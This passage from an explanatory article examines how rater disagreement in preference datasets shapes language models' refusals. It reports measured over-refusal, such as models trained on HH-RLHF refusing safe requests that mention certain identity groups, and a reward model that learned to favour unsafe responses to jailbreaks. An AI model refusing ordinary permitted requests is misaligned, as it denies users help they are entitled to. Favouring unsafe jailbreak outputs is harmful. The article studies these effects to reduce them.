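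Adding a sloppy full answer instead could have the opposite effect. If all raters liked it less than the good answer, but the 60 still preferred it to a refusal, the good answer would win an average of 80% of the votes in its comparisons and the refusal 40%. Whether a model refuses can therefore depend on which responses a developer collects. In datasets with only two responses per request, this effect could arise only indirectly, as the reward model generalises across requests.

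Raters could also exploit the rule. If more than 20 of the 60 who want full compliance claimed to prefer the lecture to the polite refusal, the polite refusal's average would drop below 60% and full compliance would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts are known to reward this kind of misreporting.

They also prove that pooling works well if hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. The reward model then ranks responses by their average value to raters. Passing noise in raters' judgments might roughly meet this condition, but lasting caution doesn't, because a cautious rater tends to favour both the polite refusal and the lecture. What the model learns therefore depends on why raters split, even when the vote shares are the same.

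Votes also don't record how much each person has at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college admissions chatbot learns from students' votes to say less about the Pell Grant, US financial aid for students from poorer families. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer other information, but the few who need the grant lose a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of each response from comparisons alone. In the coup game, the 40% who prefer the refusal might be mildly uncomfortable or seriously worried, and their votes would look the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving extra weight to strong feelings is also dangerous, because it can let the people with the most extreme preferences control the result.

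### Opposite labels on similar requests

A reward model scores a new request by its resemblance to earlier ones. If raters give opposite verdicts on similar requests, the model may rely on any superficial feature that helps predict the labels. Suppose refusals win 60% of pairs whose requests contain the word "overthrow" and 30% of the rest, because the word is more common in harmful requests. A reward model that relied only on this word would learn score gaps of 0.41 and −0.85. With even starting odds and a β of 0.1, the language model would turn this weak association into a firm rule that no rater intended, refusing 98% of requests with the word and 0.02% of those without it.

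The audit by Chehbouni and colleagues provides evidence that models pick up such cues from HH-RLHF. The researchers read about 4,200 responses that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% failed, for example by misunderstanding the request or producing nonsense, and 43.7% were harmful but presumably better than the alternative.

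The team then trained three older models that had little or no previous safety training. They trained each on the helpfulness half alone, the full dataset, or a version that left out conversations whose prompts mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested the models on XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them.

| Model | Training data | Safe requests refused | Unsafe requests refused |
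|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full dataset | 33.74% | 61.24% |
| GPT-2 Large | Without identity terms | 23.18% | 49.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.08% | 1.40% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full dataset | 16.00% | 44.24% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Without identity terms | 17.17% | 39.34% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.13% | 0.98% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full dataset | 25.95% | 62.54% |
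| OPT 2.7B | Without identity terms | 21.41% | 59.30% |

Adding the harmlessness half greatly increased refusals of safe requests in all three models. In a second test, the team inserted different identity terms into the same safe requests. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those with "Hispanic", but 30% with "young" and 20% with "older". Words such as "young" were more common in the helpfulness half, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness half.

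Removing the identity terms reduced refusals of safe requests in GPT-2 and OPT, but not in Pythia. This suggests the terms had become cues for refusing, but the filtered dataset was also smaller, and the models trained on it refused fewer unsafe requests too.

The refusal rates are probably overestimates, because Chehbouni and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model doesn't understand the question. They note that the models had started apologizing in this way, and that "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset. Some of the apparent overcaution may therefore be an inability to answer that the models learned in training.

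The rates are also far from the near-certain behaviour in the earlier calculations, despite a β of 0.1. An average of 34% could come from a model that almost always refuses a third of the requests and almost never refuses the rest. DPO training also made only two passes through the data, so it may have ended well before reaching the ideal solution.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) defines a trigger as the wording left after removing the openly harmful parts of a request used in safety training. For example, removing "bomb" from "step-by-step instructions for building a bomb" leaves a phrase that could also begin a harmless request, such as one about building shelves. The paper reports that the harmless requests models refuse are closer to these triggers in the models' internal representations than the harmless requests they answer.

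Both studies measured a connection between harmless wording and over-refusal, but neither measured how much rater disagreement contributes to it. The HH-RLHF labels don't show which pairs would have divided several raters, so the idea that conflicting votes make models rely more on such wording is only an inference.

### Mixing datasets that disagree

Developers often combine preference datasets, some of which favor refusals while others favor answers. Suppose raters prefer refusals in 10% of the labels in one dataset and 80% in another, on similar requests about coups. In an equal mixture, 45% of the labels favor refusal, and a model that starts out equally likely to refuse or answer, trained with a β of 0.1, will refuse 12% of the time. If the cautious dataset's share rises from 50% to 60%, 52% of the labels favor refusal and the model refuses 69% of the time. A developer who adjusted the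 mixture to improve the model's writing could unintentionally switch it from usually answering these requests to usually refusing them.

Movva and colleagues warn that combining datasets may create contradictory signals about refusing, but they didn't train models on mixtures to check. The signals are contradictory only where the datasets' requests overlap. If the model could tell the datasets apart, it might instead learn from one to answer ordinary requests and from the other to refuse provocative ones, which may be what the developer wants.

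Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a version of this test with the two halves of HH-RLHF. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In each pair, one response was safe and the other complied. They also measured how often each reward model's scores matched crowdworkers' judgments of which response to an ordinary request was more helpful.

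| Training data | Jailbreaks where the unsafe response scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was less safe than the one trained on harmlessness and a worse judge of helpfulness than the one trained on helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that mixing the two objectives is one cause of jailbreaks. The table supports this for reward models, but the team did not train chatbots with them. Jailbreak prompts also aren't typical borderline requests.

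They also developed reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness half and 77% on the harmlessness half, but only 53% on the two combined. The method could therefore detect that the combined votes depended on something missing from the data, even without labels for which question the crowdworkers had answered.

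Such a model also allows a more cautious scoring rule. When the team scored each response by the low end of its range (the 1st percentile), the unsafe response scored higher in 13.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 32.1% when they used the same model's average scores. Agreement on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, two points below the ordinary combined model.

This rule is somewhat like refusing if anyone objects. Suppose 90% of raters would give a full answer a score of 10 and the other 10% would give it −10, while everyone gives the refusal 0. The full answer has the higher average, 8, but the rule would override the 90% and choose the refusal because the low end of its scores is higher. If a few raters scored the refusal below −10, the rule could instead override those who prefer to refuse.

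### Dropping contested pairs

Developers can avoid contradictory labels by removing the pairs that raters disagree on. Kraus and Kroll describe a long-standing practice of treating disagreement as a sign that an item is too hard and leaving that item out of the training data. If the disagreement comes from values, this filter removes the examples a model needs to learn where people draw the line between answering and refusing.

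Suppose requests range from 0 (harmless) to 10 (plainly dangerous). Raters agree that the model should answer those up to 3 and refuse those from 7 upwards, and the developer drops everything in between from the training data. A model that starts refusing at 4 fits the remaining data as well as one that starts at 6. Its behaviour on the dropped requests will depend on its starting tendencies and on which remaining examples those requests resemble. Nobody's preference decides how the model handles them, so dropping them is hard to defend as a compromise between the two sides.

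Filtering also distorts the data on contested requests that remain by chance. If 40% of raters prefer the refusal and the developer keeps only pairs on which all five raters agree, about 9% of such pairs remain, and the refusal wins in 12% of those. The score gap grows to −2.03, five times the gap from single votes, so a model trained on the remaining pairs would treat a 60–40 division almost as a consensus.

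These effects follow from the arithmetic and from how models generalise, but there is no direct evidence on refusals. The HelpSteer datasets use filters of this kind, but no published study compares refusal behaviour with and without them. A developer could make this comparison by training two models on the same filtered data, adding the contested refusal pairs back for only one, and testing both on new borderline requests.

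### Training on every vote

The closest experiment concerns toxic language. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender for toxicity and four other qualities, using five-point scales. The responses came from a model without safety training, and each of the 1,761 responses received about three ratings. The team then used DPO to train seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1.

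| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Use the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Pick one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than using majority labels did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful safety information that majority labels and consensus filters discard.

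Part of the difference may come from the amount of data. Raters gave 5,475 toxicity ratings, but taking a majority left only one label per response. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so the consensus method probably had fewer than 300 labels to learn from. In the idealised calculation for the coup game, keeping every vote moves the model less than majority labels do, but in a short training run, three times as many examples can move it further.

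Averaging also leaves one label per response, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating, so the quantity of data probably isn't the whole explanation. But majority voting was at a particular disadvantage in this experiment, because two or three raters choosing among five ratings often produce no most common one, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. Majority labels may have been little better than random picks, which would explain why the two results are so close. An odd number of raters choosing between a refusal and a helpful response can't tie, so the 53% figure may not apply to that case.

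The experiment also didn't measure refusals. A model that declined every request would produce very little toxic language, so some of the reduction could have come from refusing more. Keeping every vote includes every rater's judgment in the training data, but the model still has to respond in some way. If it became less toxic by refusing more, it would override raters who found the responses acceptable and users who wanted an answer.

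This method doesn't work directly on datasets with only one vote per pair. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) simulated the missing votes. They had a Llama 3 model judge each pair ten times and trained a reward model to separate the two responses by a wider margin when more of the simulated votes agreed. The margin is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.2 for a 6–4 split and 0 for a tie.

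The team tested the method on 150 pairs, for which three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for requests with several good answers. On the 25 pairs from HH-RLHF, it stayed at 0.97. The small test provides no evidence of an improvement on refusals. The simulated votes could also introduce bias. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judge usually chose the complying response when people were split, so simulated raters might make cautious people seem rarer than they are.

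### Relabelling Chatbot Arena

Developers can also decide that some votes are wrong and reverse them. Movva and colleagues did this with Chatbot Arena, where refusals usually lose. They ranked the pairs by the strength of the refusal feature and swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the strongest examples. They then trained reward models on the original and altered data and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the best response the highest score.

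With the original labels, the reward model chose correctly in 8.9% of the safety tests, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It had learned from users' votes to favour unsafe responses. With 1,000 labels reversed, its accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on maths, instruction following and the benchmark's other tests.

A small intervention had a large measured effect, but on a reward model rather than a chatbot. The result also doesn't show how the intervention affected borderline requests. Safety scores could improve even if the reward model had also learned to favour refusals of harmless requests, and the results for other abilities might not reveal this.

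Relabelling openly overrides the people who asked the questions and voted for an answer. That is easy to justify when the answer helps someone commit a serious crime, but the method selects pairs by a statistical feature, and Movva and colleagues' examples include refusals that reasonable people could dispute. A developer could reduce the risk of overriding reasonable votes by having several people review the selected pairs and reversing only the labels that nearly all of them consider dangerous, since reversing the others would replace the user's judgment with the developer's.

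The same change can alter how models compare. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's rankings with reversed labels, the Elo ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A company that uses the original rankings to choose its next model therefore also accepts Arena users' preferences about refusals.

Personalisation might avoid overriding anyone's preferences. Movva and colleagues tested it on a different dataset, in which an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs to lists, against the general trend. Learning each person's taste from up to 16 conversations slightly improved predictions of their other choices. The researchers recommend limiting personalisation to low-risk features such as formatting.

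Letting users choose how cautious their model is would help only some of the people who disagree about refusals. A user who finds violent games unpleasant could choose a more cautious model. But a rater who fears that help with a game about a coup might assist a real plotter gains nothing from this setting, because the plotter would choose a permissive model.
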